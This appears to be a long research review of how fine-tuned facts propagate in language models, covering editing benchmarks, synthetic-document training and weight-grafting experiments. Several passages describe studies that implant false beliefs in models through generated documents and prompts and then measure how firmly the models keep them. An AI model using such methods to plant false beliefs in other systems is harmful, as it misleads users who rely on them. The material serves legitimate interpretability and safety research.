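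This could be because question-and-answer text gives the model practice at retrieving a fact, or because it resembles the test. GPT-4o wrote the test questions and one version of the training text, and Llama-2 wrote another version. Removing the questions and answers lowered accuracy much more for GPT-4o's version than for Llama-2's. Abonizio and colleagues checked that no generated question duplicated a test question, but they suspect that GPT-4o wrote similar ones. For plain paraphrases, it made no significant difference which model wrote them.

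As the amount of varied training text grew, the model's average score on seven benchmarks of general ability rose slightly and then fell. But paraphrases, which produced the least text, caused no clear decline.

The test questions cover the content of the articles and don't require the model to combine it with other knowledge, so the study supports varied wording as a way to teach stated facts. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which trains models on synthetic documents about false facts, also supports this conclusion. In that study, Claude revised a set of poor documents. Stating the false fact directly and making the documents consistent with one another strengthened the model's belief more than making them realistic did.

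### Do these studies test the same ability?

O'Neill and colleagues' control and the PropMEND ablation use paraphrases differently, so their apparently conflicting results may be compatible. O'Neill and colleagues trained the model itself on 24 restatements of each fact. In the PropMEND ablation, Liu and colleagues replaced the propagation questions in meta-training with paraphrases and lost almost all of the improvement on consequences. Those paraphrases trained only the hypernetwork, and each update still came from a single statement of the new fact. The ablation shows that an update can generalize to paraphrases of a fact without generalizing to its consequences, but it didn't test fine-tuning the model on many paraphrases.

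The questions also differ in whether the model can write out intermediate steps. The question about the Zorvathine vessel names the metal, and the model answers in free text. It can write that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, note that liquid nitrogen is much colder, and conclude that the vessel would melt. Liu and colleagues trained their model to give short answers, so to name the currency of the country where Adam Jacobson was born, it has to retrieve the country and then the currency without writing the country down. Varied wording might make a fact easier to state in an answer without making it available for a step the model doesn't write down.

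Other results also suggest that varied wording and added consequences each help mainly with the questions closest to them. Berglund and colleagues trained on 30 paraphrases of each fact, and their models could still almost never recall the facts in reverse. ChainEdit is close to the opposite test, because it adds derived facts to an edit instead of many rewordings. It produced large gains on the kinds of consequence its rules target but much smaller ones on chained questions. Neither method has been enough when the model must use a fact missing from the training text without writing out that step.

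Distillation complicates the comparison, because the consequences can come from the teacher's probabilities instead of the text. This is how even random texts could help in Padmanabhan and colleagues' ablation. O'Neill and colleagues likewise found that, for distillation with LoRA, repeating or varying the prompts made little difference to the accuracy gap after one fact was inserted.

To compare the two directly, researchers could fine-tune a model on 24 restatements of each story about someone like Jacobson, then ask it Liu and colleagues' questions twice, once requiring an immediate answer and once letting it write out its reasoning. If varied wording only makes the country easier to state, accuracy should rise mainly when the model can write the country down first. If accuracy also rises for immediate answers, restatements can also help the model reason without writing anything out. Training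 a second group of models on the consequences in one fixed wording, for the same number of training steps, would show how much the consequences help on their own.

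## Which tests separate a changed entity from a longer list of trained prompts?

Many of the scores in the previous sections come from two 2023 benchmarks, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, which test whether a new fact changes a model's answers to related questions. A model whose representation of the entity has changed should do well on them, but so might a model trained on the right questions, or one that repeats the inserted answer whenever a question seems related. Whether a test can distinguish these cases depends on which questions it includes and what the training text left out.

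### How RippleEdits generates its questions

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits from Wikidata, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Half of the 4,000 edits in RippleEdits are real facts that had recently been added to Wikidata. The other half are false facts about randomly chosen entities or ones with popular Wikipedia pages. The researchers created these by replacing the object of a true fact with another of the same type. For example, the capital of France might become London.

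Sentence templates and logical rules written for 54 relations generate an average of 19 to 27 questions per edit. The table shows the six types of question for the edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

| Type | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's profession |
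| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, other than Nicholas Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

For Compositionality II and subject aliasing, the expected answer is always the inserted object, but for Compositionality I, the answer usually doesn't appear in the edit. This distinction mattered for PropMEND's scores. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting, but some aliases, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", contain the edited name, so those questions don't require the model to connect two unrelated names.

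Relation specificity questions, which test facts about the entity that the edit should leave unchanged, can reveal an edit that changes the entity too much. After ROME edited facts about popular entities, LLaMA-7B answered only 20.6% of these questions correctly, though it had answered all of them correctly before the edits. When the edit was given in the prompt instead, it answered 78.0% correctly. ROME changes what the model computes at the subject's name, so a changed entity representation can come with heavy damage to the model's other knowledge of that entity.

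### How MQuAKE tests chains of facts

Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE from chains of two to four facts. For example, after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, a model should also change its answer to who is married to the prime minister. Some edits are counterfactual, while others reflect real changes over time. They removed chains containing facts that GPT-J couldn't recall, then measured recall of the edited facts, recall of each fact in the chain, and accuracy on the multi-hop question.

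Before any editing, GPT-J answered fewer than half of the multi-hop questions correctly, even though it could recall every fact they required. After editing with ROME, it answered fewer than a tenth correctly. Because the unedited model already failed more than half of the questions, a failure on one of them after training is weak evidence that the new fact was stored badly.

A correct answer can also be misleading if the model reached it through wrong intermediate facts. *PokeMQA* (2023) therefore counts a question as solved only if the model's intermediate answers match the correct chain of facts. This test requires the model to write out its steps, so it can't check answers given without them.

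*DeepEdit* introduced a smaller version of the benchmark, MQuAKE-2002, to avoid the conflicts between edits that make some of the listed answers wrong.

### When the model lacks the other fact

Suppose a model is trained on the fact that Mara Velling was born in South Korea, but it can't name the currency of the country where she was born. This alone doesn't show whether training failed to make her birthplace usable or the model never learned that South Korea uses the won.

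The same problem affects average scores. Let k be the share of questions for which the model knows the other facts it needs, s the share of those it answers correctly, and g its success rate on the rest. Its accuracy is:

A = k · s + (1 − k) · g

Suppose two models both score 30% and never answer correctly by chance, so g is 0. The first has learned the other facts needed for 40% of the questions, so it succeeds on three-quarters of those it could have answered. The second has learned them for every question, so it succeeds on only 30%. The new fact therefore propagates much better in the first model.

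Cohen and colleagues deal with this by testing a model only on questions for which it already has the background knowledge. For instance, they check that it can name the new object's children before asking about the subject's new siblings. This filter kept 29% of the questions about recent facts for GPT-2, but 94% of those about popular entities for GPT-3. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) mainly uses the popular entities for this reason.

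The edit can also damage the unedited fact that a two-hop question depends on. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* therefore reports post-edit accuracy separately for the edited fact, the unedited fact and the two-hop question.

RippleEdits also leaves out failed edits, which can make a weak method look good. Suppose one method inserts 20 of 100 facts and the model uses 15 of them correctly, while another inserts 95 and the model uses 57 correctly. The first scores 75% and the second 60%, even though the second produced almost four times as many correct results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that between 18 and 99 of 100 edits counted as successful, depending on the method and model, and warns against comparing the resulting scores directly. Researchers could avoid the problem by also reporting accuracy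 over all attempted edits, or by comparing methods on the edits that succeeded for all of them.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose a developer trains a model on facts about many invented people. The text about Velling includes only her birthplace in various wordings, but the text about other people also includes questions about the currency of their country of birth. No text about anyone mentions dialling codes. The developer could then use six tests:

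- New wording: "In which city did Mara Velling come into the world?"
- Alias: "Where was Ines Arden born?", after separate training that Velling publishes music under that name.
- Unseen relation: "What is the dialling code of the country where Mara Velling was born?"
- Reversal: "Name a composer born in Seoul", scored by whether Velling's name has become more probable than other invented names.
- Multi-hop: "What is the currency of the country where Mara Velling was born?"
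- Open-ended use: "Plan Mara Velling's journey from London to the city of her birth."

The currency and dialling code questions both require more than one hop, but the model was trained to infer other people's currencies and not their dialling codes.

The table gives the predictions of entity-attached storage, prompt coverage and relation-bound propagation. The last is the possibility, suggested by PropMEND, that a new fact propagates only along relations that training covered. A pass means accuracy close to the in-context baseline.

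| Hypothesis | New wording | Alias | Unseen relation | Reversal | Multi-hop | Open-ended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-attached storage | Pass | Pass if the model connects the names | Pass | Fail | Pass, unless the model retrieves the fact too late | Pass |
| Prompt coverage | Pass only if close to a trained wording | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail, unless the task resembles a trained prompt |
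| Relation-bound propagation | Pass | No clear prediction | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass if it needs only trained relations |

The dialling code question is the most useful because only entity-attached storage predicts that the model will answer it correctly. The currency question separates relation-bound propagation from prompt coverage, at least if prompt coverage requires examples about Velling herself. If a model can learn a question form from examples about other people, as Wu and colleagues' results suggest, the two hypotheses become hard to distinguish.

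Testing with new wordings is much less informative. A developer would have to decide how different a question must be from the training text before it counts as untrained, and ordinary fine-tuning on varied paraphrases already does well on reworded questions.

### Why some results don't settle the matter

Failing the reversal test isn't evidence against entity-attached storage. If training changes what the model computes at "Mara Velling", that change has an effect only when her name is in the input, and "Name a composer born in Seoul" doesn't contain it. To answer it, the model would also need to learn a connection from Seoul or the description to her name. A model that succeeds on reversals may only have learned this second connection separately, which is one possible explanation for DCT's improvement on them.

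A multi-hop failure is harder to interpret because the model might store the fact at Velling's name but retrieve it too late. Eden Biran and colleagues (2024) found in *Hopping Too Late* that models start the second step of a two-hop question only after identifying the intermediate entity, and that the remaining layers sometimes lack the knowledge to finish. They tested this by copying internal vectors from later layers back into earlier ones. In up to 66% of previously failed cases, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer. In Velling's case, the model might work out "South Korea" only after passing the layers that could have supplied "+82".

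Letting the model write out its reasoning would avoid this problem but make the test less useful for choosing between the hypotheses, because prompt coverage and entity-attached storage would both predict success. A model that had learned only to complete "Mara Velling was born in" could write "Seoul" and then, with that word in its context, recall the dialling code from pretraining.

A more informative test requires an immediate answer and compares Velling with real people whose birthplaces the model learned in pretraining. If the model can give the dialling code of a real composer's birth country but not of Velling's, the format of the question can't explain the difference. If the model fails on both, the result is weak evidence about how training stored the new fact. Shi made a similar comparison between new and original facts and found a large gap.

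A correct answer does not help distinguish the three hypotheses when the consequence was in the training text, because all three predict that answer. High accuracy on such questions can still show that a training method is useful in practice.

### Making a comparison fair

Before comparing methods, a developer should search the generated training text for the test questions and answers, including paraphrases. For example, "People use the won where Velling was born" answers the currency question in different words. The developer could use a language model to find paraphrases, check a sample by hand, and report separate scores for questions whose answers appeared in training. The search should also cover the inserted fact itself, because some benchmark answers are copied from it.

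At least one whole relation should be left out of training for every subject, not just for Velling. Otherwise, the results could be explained by propagation that works only for trained relations. The relation should also be absent from the examples in the prompts used to generate the training text and from the facts used to train a hypernetwork.

A fair comparison also requires similar amounts and varieties of training text for each method. If one model trains on a single sentence and another on 600,000 tokens in seven styles, a difference in their scores could come from the extra text rather than the training objective. The number of weight updates matters too, because more training can increase both learning and forgetting.

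The results should include the score before training, the in-context baseline, and answers to other questions about the same subject and about unrelated subjects. Cohen and colleagues didn't test distant facts, such as whether an edit to France's capital changes the population of Poland, because it is hard to determine automatically which facts an edit should leave unchanged. This is easier with invented people. An edit to Velling's birthplace shouldn't change her birth year or anyone else's dialling code.

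The scoring rule also matters. RippleEdits accepts an answer if the expected name appears anywhere in up to 20 generated tokens, so a model could get credit for mentioning the inserted object along with other names. The gap O'Neill and colleagues reported between strict and lenient grading shows how much the rule can affect a score.

### A broader set of tests

*Believe It or Not*, by Slocum, Minder and colleagues, has the widest range of tests so far. They inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than those in most of the editing experiments. The facts ranged from plausible claims about events after the model's training, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

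Slocum and colleagues compared three methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. For editing, they broke each fact into short claims and inserted them with AlphaEdit, which, like ROME, overwrites associations between a subject and an object. For synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

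The tests of generality included practical tasks, questions about indirect consequences, and rough estimates. For the false fact that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety in commercial kitchens, or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Prompting and SDF usually produced answers consistent with the false fact, although both did worse on the most blatant falsehoods. Editing did poorly throughout, often inserting one aspect of a fact without affecting the rest.

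SDF's success on oven code is evidence that an inserted fact can affect more than prompts resembling the training documents, which look very different from programming tasks. The inserted facts also affected answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. But each set of documents came from a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true, including some of its implications, so the documents may have contained some of the consequences tested.

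One experiment varied the number of different prompts used to generate a fixed total of 40,000 documents. At the lowest setting, the model trained only on paraphrases of the description. More variety greatly improved the scores for generality but made little difference on direct questions about the fact, so a test that only asked the model to state the fact would not have detected the improvement. The more varied documents might also have contained more inferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from varied wording or added consequences.

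The robustness tests measured how easily the model abandoned the fact. In one, the model was told that it had just been fine-tuned on something false. In another, it was asked to find errors in text that agreed with the fact. In a third, another model argued against the fact over four turns. The prompted model often gave up the fact, while the SDF models usually kept all but the least plausible facts. More reasoning made little difference, at least up to 1,200 tokens. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the model changed its position in at most about 10% of cases.

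These tests reveal more about how strongly a model holds a fact than about how training stored it. A model could attach Velling's birthplace to her name and still agree with a user who insists she was born in Paris. But some failures suggest that the answer depended on the kind of question. The model given the false gravity law used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

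### What the truth probes measured

A probe is a simple classifier meant to detect a property from a model's internal vectors. Slocum and colleagues trained one to separate true statements from false ones, using 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to statements about the inserted facts. They counted an insertion as successful if the probe classified the inserted claim as true and the original fact as false. Prompting and SDF both did well on this measure, except on the most blatant falsehoods.

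The probe only tests whether the model's internal vectors for the inserted claim resemble its vectors for true statements as it processes the text. Prompting can produce this resemblance without changing any weights, so passing the test can't show that a model has stored a fact at an entity's name.

In a stricter version, researchers trained a probe to find any linear difference between inserted falsehoods and true statements. They inserted 20 false facts and 20 true ones into Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 topics they hadn't inserted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The probe identified most of the false facts, but only two of the five about recent events before the model's training and none of those about events after it.

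The model may believe a false fact even when the probe detects it. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" unusually often, which may have left traces that the probe could detect. Neither probe tests whether the representation of an entity gives access to its new attributes. A more relevant probe for Velling would be trained on questions about real people, then used to look for South Korea in the vector at the end of her name.

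Other measurements suggest that some of what SDF teaches isn't tied to the topic. Models trained without the web pages sometimes brought up the inserted fact in response to distantly related questions. The researchers also compared Qwen3-1.7B's internal vectors before and after such training, using ordinary web text unrelated to the fact. The average difference contained recognisable information about it. If training had changed only what the model computes at the entity's name, text without the name shouldn't have produced this difference. Mixing in web pages reduced the problem, as did starting each training document with a marker that the model wasn't trained to predict.

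### Is the prompted model a fair reference?

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) show in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* that the in-context baseline can be misleading when the fact is false. They put each false fact in a marked section of Qwen3-8B's system prompt and tested whether the model treated it as its own knowledge.

In one experiment with 80 facts, an unmodified model given the fact in its prompt acted on it in 30% of responses, but in only 8% did it do so without citing the prompt as its source. When a user challenged the fact twice, the model kept to it in 0.6% of conversations. A model trained on documents about a false fact may therefore do better than this in-context baseline because the prompted model often doesn't treat the fact as true, which lowers the baseline.

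Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's internal vectors into words and counted how many of the ten top-ranked words meant something like "false" or "wrong". Across the middle layers, the unmodified model averaged 0.534 such words at the end of a false fact in its prompt and 0.007 at the end of a true one, so its internal state differed sharply between the two. Models trained on documents about a single false fact averaged 0.006 for that fact and 0.324 for other false facts.

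In context distillation, the student may copy the teacher's rejection of a false fact, as Padmanabhan and colleagues suspected in the case of the Eiffel Tower.

Sutradhar and Roger could make the model accept facts in its prompt more readily. They trained it on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in the prompt, then tested it on facts it hadn't trained on. On simple questions, the share of responses that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000. A version trained on about 1,000 facts kept to the fact after two challenges in 47% of conversations, and its internal count of words for falsehood fell to 0.013.

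That model might be a better reference for false facts than the unmodified one. But the internal count didn't predict which facts the model would keep when challenged, so a low count isn't reliable evidence that the model will keep a particular fact.

Training on documents can also affect tests that use invented people. The unmodified model gave invented entities, such as the mineral orrenite, an average probability of 0.8% of being real. Across 25 models, each trained on documents about one false fact, the average was 34.3%. A model might therefore answer questions about Mara Velling more readily because it has started treating unfamiliar names as real. Testing the model on a second group of invented people who don't appear in the training text would show how much of any improvement comes from this.

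The in-context baseline is still useful for Velling despite the problem with false facts, because the model has no earlier belief about where she was born. An answer that cites the prompt, such as "According to the prompt, she was born in Seoul, so the currency is the won", also counts as correct when testing propagation. The wording of the prompt could still affect the baseline. Cohen and colleagues introduced each edit with "Imagine that", and in a sample of 100 questions about logical consequences, GPT-3 declined to answer 49%, compared with 28% for LLaMA. A low baseline may therefore reflect refusals instead of an inability to infer the answer. Trying several prompts and adding real people as a second reference would help distinguish the two.

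## Where in the network do facts trained this way end up?

To find where a network stores an inserted fact, researchers change one part of the network, leave the rest alone, and check whether the answer changes. Neither the model's answers alone nor truth probes can show the location. For example, a model that gives the correct dialling code for Mara Velling's country of birth may have retrieved the country when it processed her name or just before it answered. If it gives the wrong code, the country may still be stored at her name.

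### Swapping weights one token at a time

The usual intervention, activation patching, copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. The vector at a given layer also contains what earlier layers computed for that token, and the copy overwrites all of it, so it is hard to tell whether the layer retrieved the fact or only passed it along. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) therefore swap weights instead of vectors in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, later retitled *Dynamic Weight Grafting* after the method.

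For the prompt "Mara Velling was born in", it would work as follows:

1. The researcher keeps two versions of the model, the original and the fine-tuned one.
2. The original model reads the prompt one token at a time. At chosen tokens, the researcher replaces some or all of its weights with the fine-tuned ones.
3. The model saves what later tokens will need when they attend to this token, and the researcher restores the original weights.
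4. After the last token, the researcher checks whether "Seoul" is among the most probable next tokens.

If the model still produces "Seoul" when the fine-tuned weights are active only at "Mara Velling", training must have changed what the model computes at her name, in a form the original weights can use. Nief and colleagues call this the enrichment pathway. If the model still produces "Seoul" when the fine-tuned weights are active only at the final token, the fact must come from the weights there, because the original weights processed the name and its representation contains nothing from the new training. This is the recall pathway.

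Nief and colleagues tested four models (Llama 3.2, Gemma 1.1, GPT2-XL and Pythia) with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters. The main dataset pairs real actors as co-stars in 1,000 invented films. Each film appears in about ten training texts, made from templates for short articles, single sentences, and questions with answers. Test prompts look like "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and an answer counts as correct if the co-star's name begins with one of the model's five most probable next tokens.

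Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the final token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy in all four models. Using them everywhere except those two places recovered almost none. Either place alone was less effective, and the results varied between models. Using the weights only at the final token (the recall pathway) gave 53% accuracy in Gemma, compared with 100% when all the fine-tuned weights were used. Using them only at the first actor's name (the enrichment pathway) gave 28% in GPT2-XL, which seems to have the strongest enrichment pathway of the four. The results were similar when the actors were also invented, and when the training text contradicted the real casts of real films.

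These percentages overstate how often a single pathway would make the model say the right name. In one Gemma example that uses only the recall pathway, the result counts as correct even though the right token, "Uta", ranks fifth with a probability of 0.8%, while "John" has 90.1%. With stricter scoring, each pathway alone scored lower.

Recall differs from prompt coverage. The weights at the final token still need information about which actor the prompt names, and a lookup that depends on the actor could work for many wordings of the question. Nief and colleagues also tried a question ending in "named", a word unrelated to films, and the final token mattered just as much. The disadvantage of recall is that it happens late. In Gemma and Llama, most of it depended on the last quarter of the layers, specifically the MLPs and the matrix that adds the output of attention to the token's vector.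 A model that works out "South Korea" there has few layers left to find a dialling code.

The training text restates a single relation in several wordings and includes no consequences, and the test questions need only one step. This text is close to the restatements in O'Neill and colleagues' control and partly resembles Self-QA, but it lacks the inferences that DCT and Self-QA add. Nief and colleagues followed the design of *Physics of Language Models* (2023). In that study, models memorised biographies almost perfectly during pretraining, but after practice on questions about half of the people, they could answer almost none about the other half. Varying the wording of the biographies greatly improved their answers. The grafting results show that, at least in small models, varied wording doesn't put the whole fact at the name.

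In a smaller experiment with more natural text, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about new films, with five rewrites of each. Together, the name and final-token pathways again recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy, but each alone recovered less than it had with the templates.

### Which layers make a fact usable

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested the consequences of inserted facts. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and asked which language people speak in his city. They expected upstream components to identify John Doe, informative components to hold the new link from him to Tokyo, and downstream components to turn Tokyo into Japanese.

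To find the informative components, they measured how much the answer improves when a single component C receives its fine-tuned weights:

I_C = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R

R is a score for the right answer, such as its log-probability, in the original model. W_C and W′_C are the component's weights before and after fine-tuning. For each downstream component, the researchers kept the original weights but supplied the input that the component would receive in the fine-tuned model. With that input, a component that turns Tokyo into Japanese should improve the answer without any change to its own weights. In practice, they approximated these scores with gradients, which is much faster than testing every component.

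The new link was mainly in the MLPs of the early and middle layers at the tokens of John Doe's name, and late layers at the final token read out the language. Entity-attached storage predicts this for a question like the one about Velling's currency. But when the new fact came second in the chain, the useful weight changes were in late layers at the final token. In that case, the model was trained on "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

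Feng and colleagues checked this by freezing some layers during fine-tuning. The table shows how many wrong options, on average, the model ranked above the right one, so 0 is perfect. Guessing among 20 options would give 9.5.

| Layers frozen | Recall of "John Doe lives in Tokyo" | Language of his city | Recall of "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" | Mayor of the temple's city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
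| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

Recall was perfect whichever group of layers was trained, so testing recall can't show where a fact is stored. Yet the model could infer the language only if its early and middle layers had learned the fact. PropMEND likewise propagated facts less well when it updated only the layers nearest the output. But freezing the first 24 layers improved the answers about mayors, perhaps because this forced the whole fact into the late layers, where the model uses it to answer those questions.

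OLMo made these inferences after ordinary fine-tuning, which seems to conflict with the failures that Shi and Liu and colleagues found. The difference is partly due to the measure, since ranking Japanese above a limited set of other languages is easier than producing the answer. Feng and colleagues also concentrated on the learning rates at which the model inferred consequences most reliably, and at other rates it often failed. Their experiment shows where in the network a fact has to be for the model to infer its consequences, but not that ordinary fine-tuning reliably puts it there.

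### Learning to read out a consequence

Feng and colleagues propose that a model develops the downstream components when it encounters a consequence of a fact it has already learned. It can then lower its loss either by memorising the consequence or by learning to derive it from the stored fact. If the model encounters the consequence first, it has no stored fact to derive it from.

Feng and colleagues tested this with made-up words. They paired each city with a random animal, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained one copy of the model on all the "dax" facts before the "wug" implications, another in the opposite order, and a third on both mixed together. All three learned the training sentences. They then trained each copy on "dax" facts about new people and tested it on the matching "wug" statements. The copy trained on the implications first did much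 worse than the other two. They repeated the experiment on Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2 models with seven to nine billion parameters.

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a model on facts and then on their implications, and recorded how the weights changed in the second stage. They added this change to a copy that had learned facts pairing the same people with different cities. The average rank of the implications that followed from the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13, so the second stage must have taught the model something about getting from a city to its animal. When they instead added the change from training on the implications alone, as a control, the rank was 8.38. But the second-stage change also carried over some of the original answers, whose rank improved from 8.55 to 3.30.

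This result is relevant to DCT, which trains on facts and their consequences together. A model trained on the currencies of many people's birth countries might learn to derive the currency of Velling's birth country from her birthplace alone. However, the experiment paired the new people with the same cities as before and tested the same made-up relation. The result is evidence for relation-bound propagation, but it doesn't show that a model trained only on currencies could derive a dialling code.

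### Training text designed around the circuit

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) began with two-hop questions that models get wrong despite knowing both facts. They looked for the intermediate entity, such as the country in the currency question, in the model's internal vector at the final token. In Llama-3-8B, they detected it in 67.8% of the questions the model answered correctly. They detected it in only 17.7% of the questions whose second fact the model never used correctly in any two-hop question, and usually in much later layers. Copying the vector from the end of the phrase that describes the entity to the final token corrected many of these failures.

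The model failed a third group of questions even though it could use the same second fact in other questions. The intermediate entity was present at the final token in 59.8% of these cases, but the right answer appeared there in only 22.7%. Strengthening that token's vector by copying it from a later layer to an earlier one worked better here than bringing in information from elsewhere.

CaKE bases its training text on this diagnosis. After an edit that makes someone a citizen of Japan, the text includes paraphrases of the fact and two kinds of exercise. In one, three people wear clothes of different colours and the model has to give the citizenship of the person in green, so it must identify the person before it retrieves the new fact. In the other, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to retrieve the new fact and then use it to say which page shows the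 person's country of citizenship. A larger model, GLM-4-plus, writes the exercises, and LoRA trains all layers on them.

On one version of MQuAKE, Llama-3-8B answered 57.3% of multi-hop questions correctly after CaKE, compared with 27.6% after LoRA training on the facts alone and 11.5% after MEMIT. The advantage over LoRA was smaller for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, which scored 65.4% with CaKE and 53.2% with LoRA. CaKE also helped with questions that needed three or four steps, although its exercises require only two.

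CaKE's exercises use page numbers and colours, so they don't have to contain the tested consequences. This makes its results better evidence of propagation than DCT's on the same benchmark. Some overlap remains, since one example in the paper asks for the capital of a country "colored in green", and MQuAKE tests capitals. CaKE also trains on much more text per fact than the LoRA baseline. A control with as many paraphrases but no exercises would show how much the exercises add.

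There is less evidence from inside the model. Yao and colleagues changed the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship to the United Kingdom, then compared the edited models on one question, which asked for the capital of his country of citizenship. The signal for the United Kingdom at the final token was stronger after CaKE than after MEMIT or AlphaEdit, and only CaKE led to the answer "London". This shows that the intermediate entity reached where the model needed it in this case, but not whether the trained weights supplied it at Mathews's name or later.

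### When an edit at the name doesn't propagate

ROME's edits act at the subject's name by design, but they propagate poorly. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They used edits that replace a true fact with a false one, such as that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium, and looked for weights that many such edits share. They trained a single mask that sets chosen entries of the edited weight matrix to zero. The training rewarded masks that made the original answer more probable than the new one, removed few weights and otherwise preserved the model's behaviour.

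Across three models, the mask removed 4.5% to 15.3% of the weights in the edited layer. It reversed 68% to 82% of the ROME and MEMIT edits that weren't used to train it, although these involved the same ten relations as the training edits. The original answers had therefore survived most of these edits. Holmov and colleagues found that the edited layer adds an unusually strong signal and that attention in later layers overreacts to it, while the later MLPs behave much as they did before the edit. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without replacing it, and that this explains the poor propagation.

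The evidence for suppression is stronger than the evidence for that last step. Holmov and colleagues didn't measure whether edits with a weaker signal propagate better. They also call the masked weights necessary for editing, but ROME still succeeded 38% of the time when the mask was applied during editing, down from 98% without it. They didn't test fine-tuning or hypernetworks either, and Velling has no earlier birthplace for training to suppress. Still, the result shows that a change at an entity's name can make the model give one answer without giving the rest of the network a fact it can use. A test of entity-attached storage therefore has to measure both where the change is and what the model can infer from it.

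### An experiment that could decide

None of these four studies locates facts inserted by DCT, context distillation or training on implications the model wrote itself. CaKE comes closest to these methods in its training text, but it compares internal signals on only one question.

Training on consequences may favour storing a fact at the name. Suppose the training text says that Velling grew up speaking Korean, holds a South Korean passport and spent her first wages in won. Adding South Korea to the representation of her name would lower the loss on all three statements, while a lookup near the output might need a separate entry for each. But the experiment with made-up words showed that a model can learn both to derive consequences and to memorise some of them, so the balance between the two has to be measured.

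Dynamic weight grafting could measure where these facts end up. A developer would train two copies of a model with the same method on text about many invented people, leaving Velling and a group of others out of the second copy's text. Both copies would have trained on the same kinds of question and would differ mainly in what they had learned about that group. The developer would run the second copy and swap in weights from the first at chosen tokens. The text about Velling could mention the won, because DCT would probably generate text that does, but no text about anyone would mention dialling codes.

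The prompts should put the name first, as in "Mara Velling was born in a country whose dialling code is". These models process text from left to right, so the representation at "Velling" can't depend on the words after it. The swapped weights must therefore add the same thing there for every question that begins with her name. If the question came first, the weights could respond to a particular combination of wording and name.

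The table gives the accuracy that each hypothesis predicts.

| Hypothesis | All weights swapped, dialling code | Name only, currency | Name only, dialling code | Final token only, currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-attached storage | High | High | High | No clear prediction |
| Prompt coverage | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Relation-bound propagation | Low | High | Low | No clear prediction |

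The most informative result would be a correct dialling code with the new weights active only at the name. The second copy was never trained on Velling's birthplace, so the swapped weights would have to supply South Korea, and the rest of the network would have to be able to use it. If the same swap produced the correct currency but not the dialling code, training might have attached "won" to her name without storing South Korea in a form the rest of the network could use. Neither entity-attached storage nor relation-bound propagation clearly predicts the result for the final token, because a model can store a fact in both places, as the film experiments showed.

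If the model gave the right dialling code when all the weights were swapped, but not when only those at the name were, none of the three hypotheses would fit. The fact might then be in the weights that process the words between the name and the end of the prompt. This is a real possibility because Nief and colleagues found that, in GPT2-XL and Pythia, using the fine-tuned weights everywhere except the name worked much better than using them only at the final token. The developer should therefore swap the weights at "was born" separately.

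The other half of the inference could also fail. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which a model can generalize from, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. The ability of a simple linear function to read a fact from the model's internal vectors before fine-tuning predicted generalization better than the model's ability to recall the fact. The study examines likely inferences rather than strict consequences, but the same might be true of dialling codes. The developer could guard against this by choosing countries whose codes the original model can already use in two-hop questions about real people.

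Freezing layers would be an easier first test. The developer could repeat DCT or context distillation on OLMo-7B with the first 24 layers frozen, and again with the last 8 frozen. If these methods store facts at the name, freezing the early layers should remove most of the model's ability to infer dialling codes, while freezing the late ones should have little effect. The model might still answer questions about the won correctly in both cases, because it could have memorised the answers from the training text.
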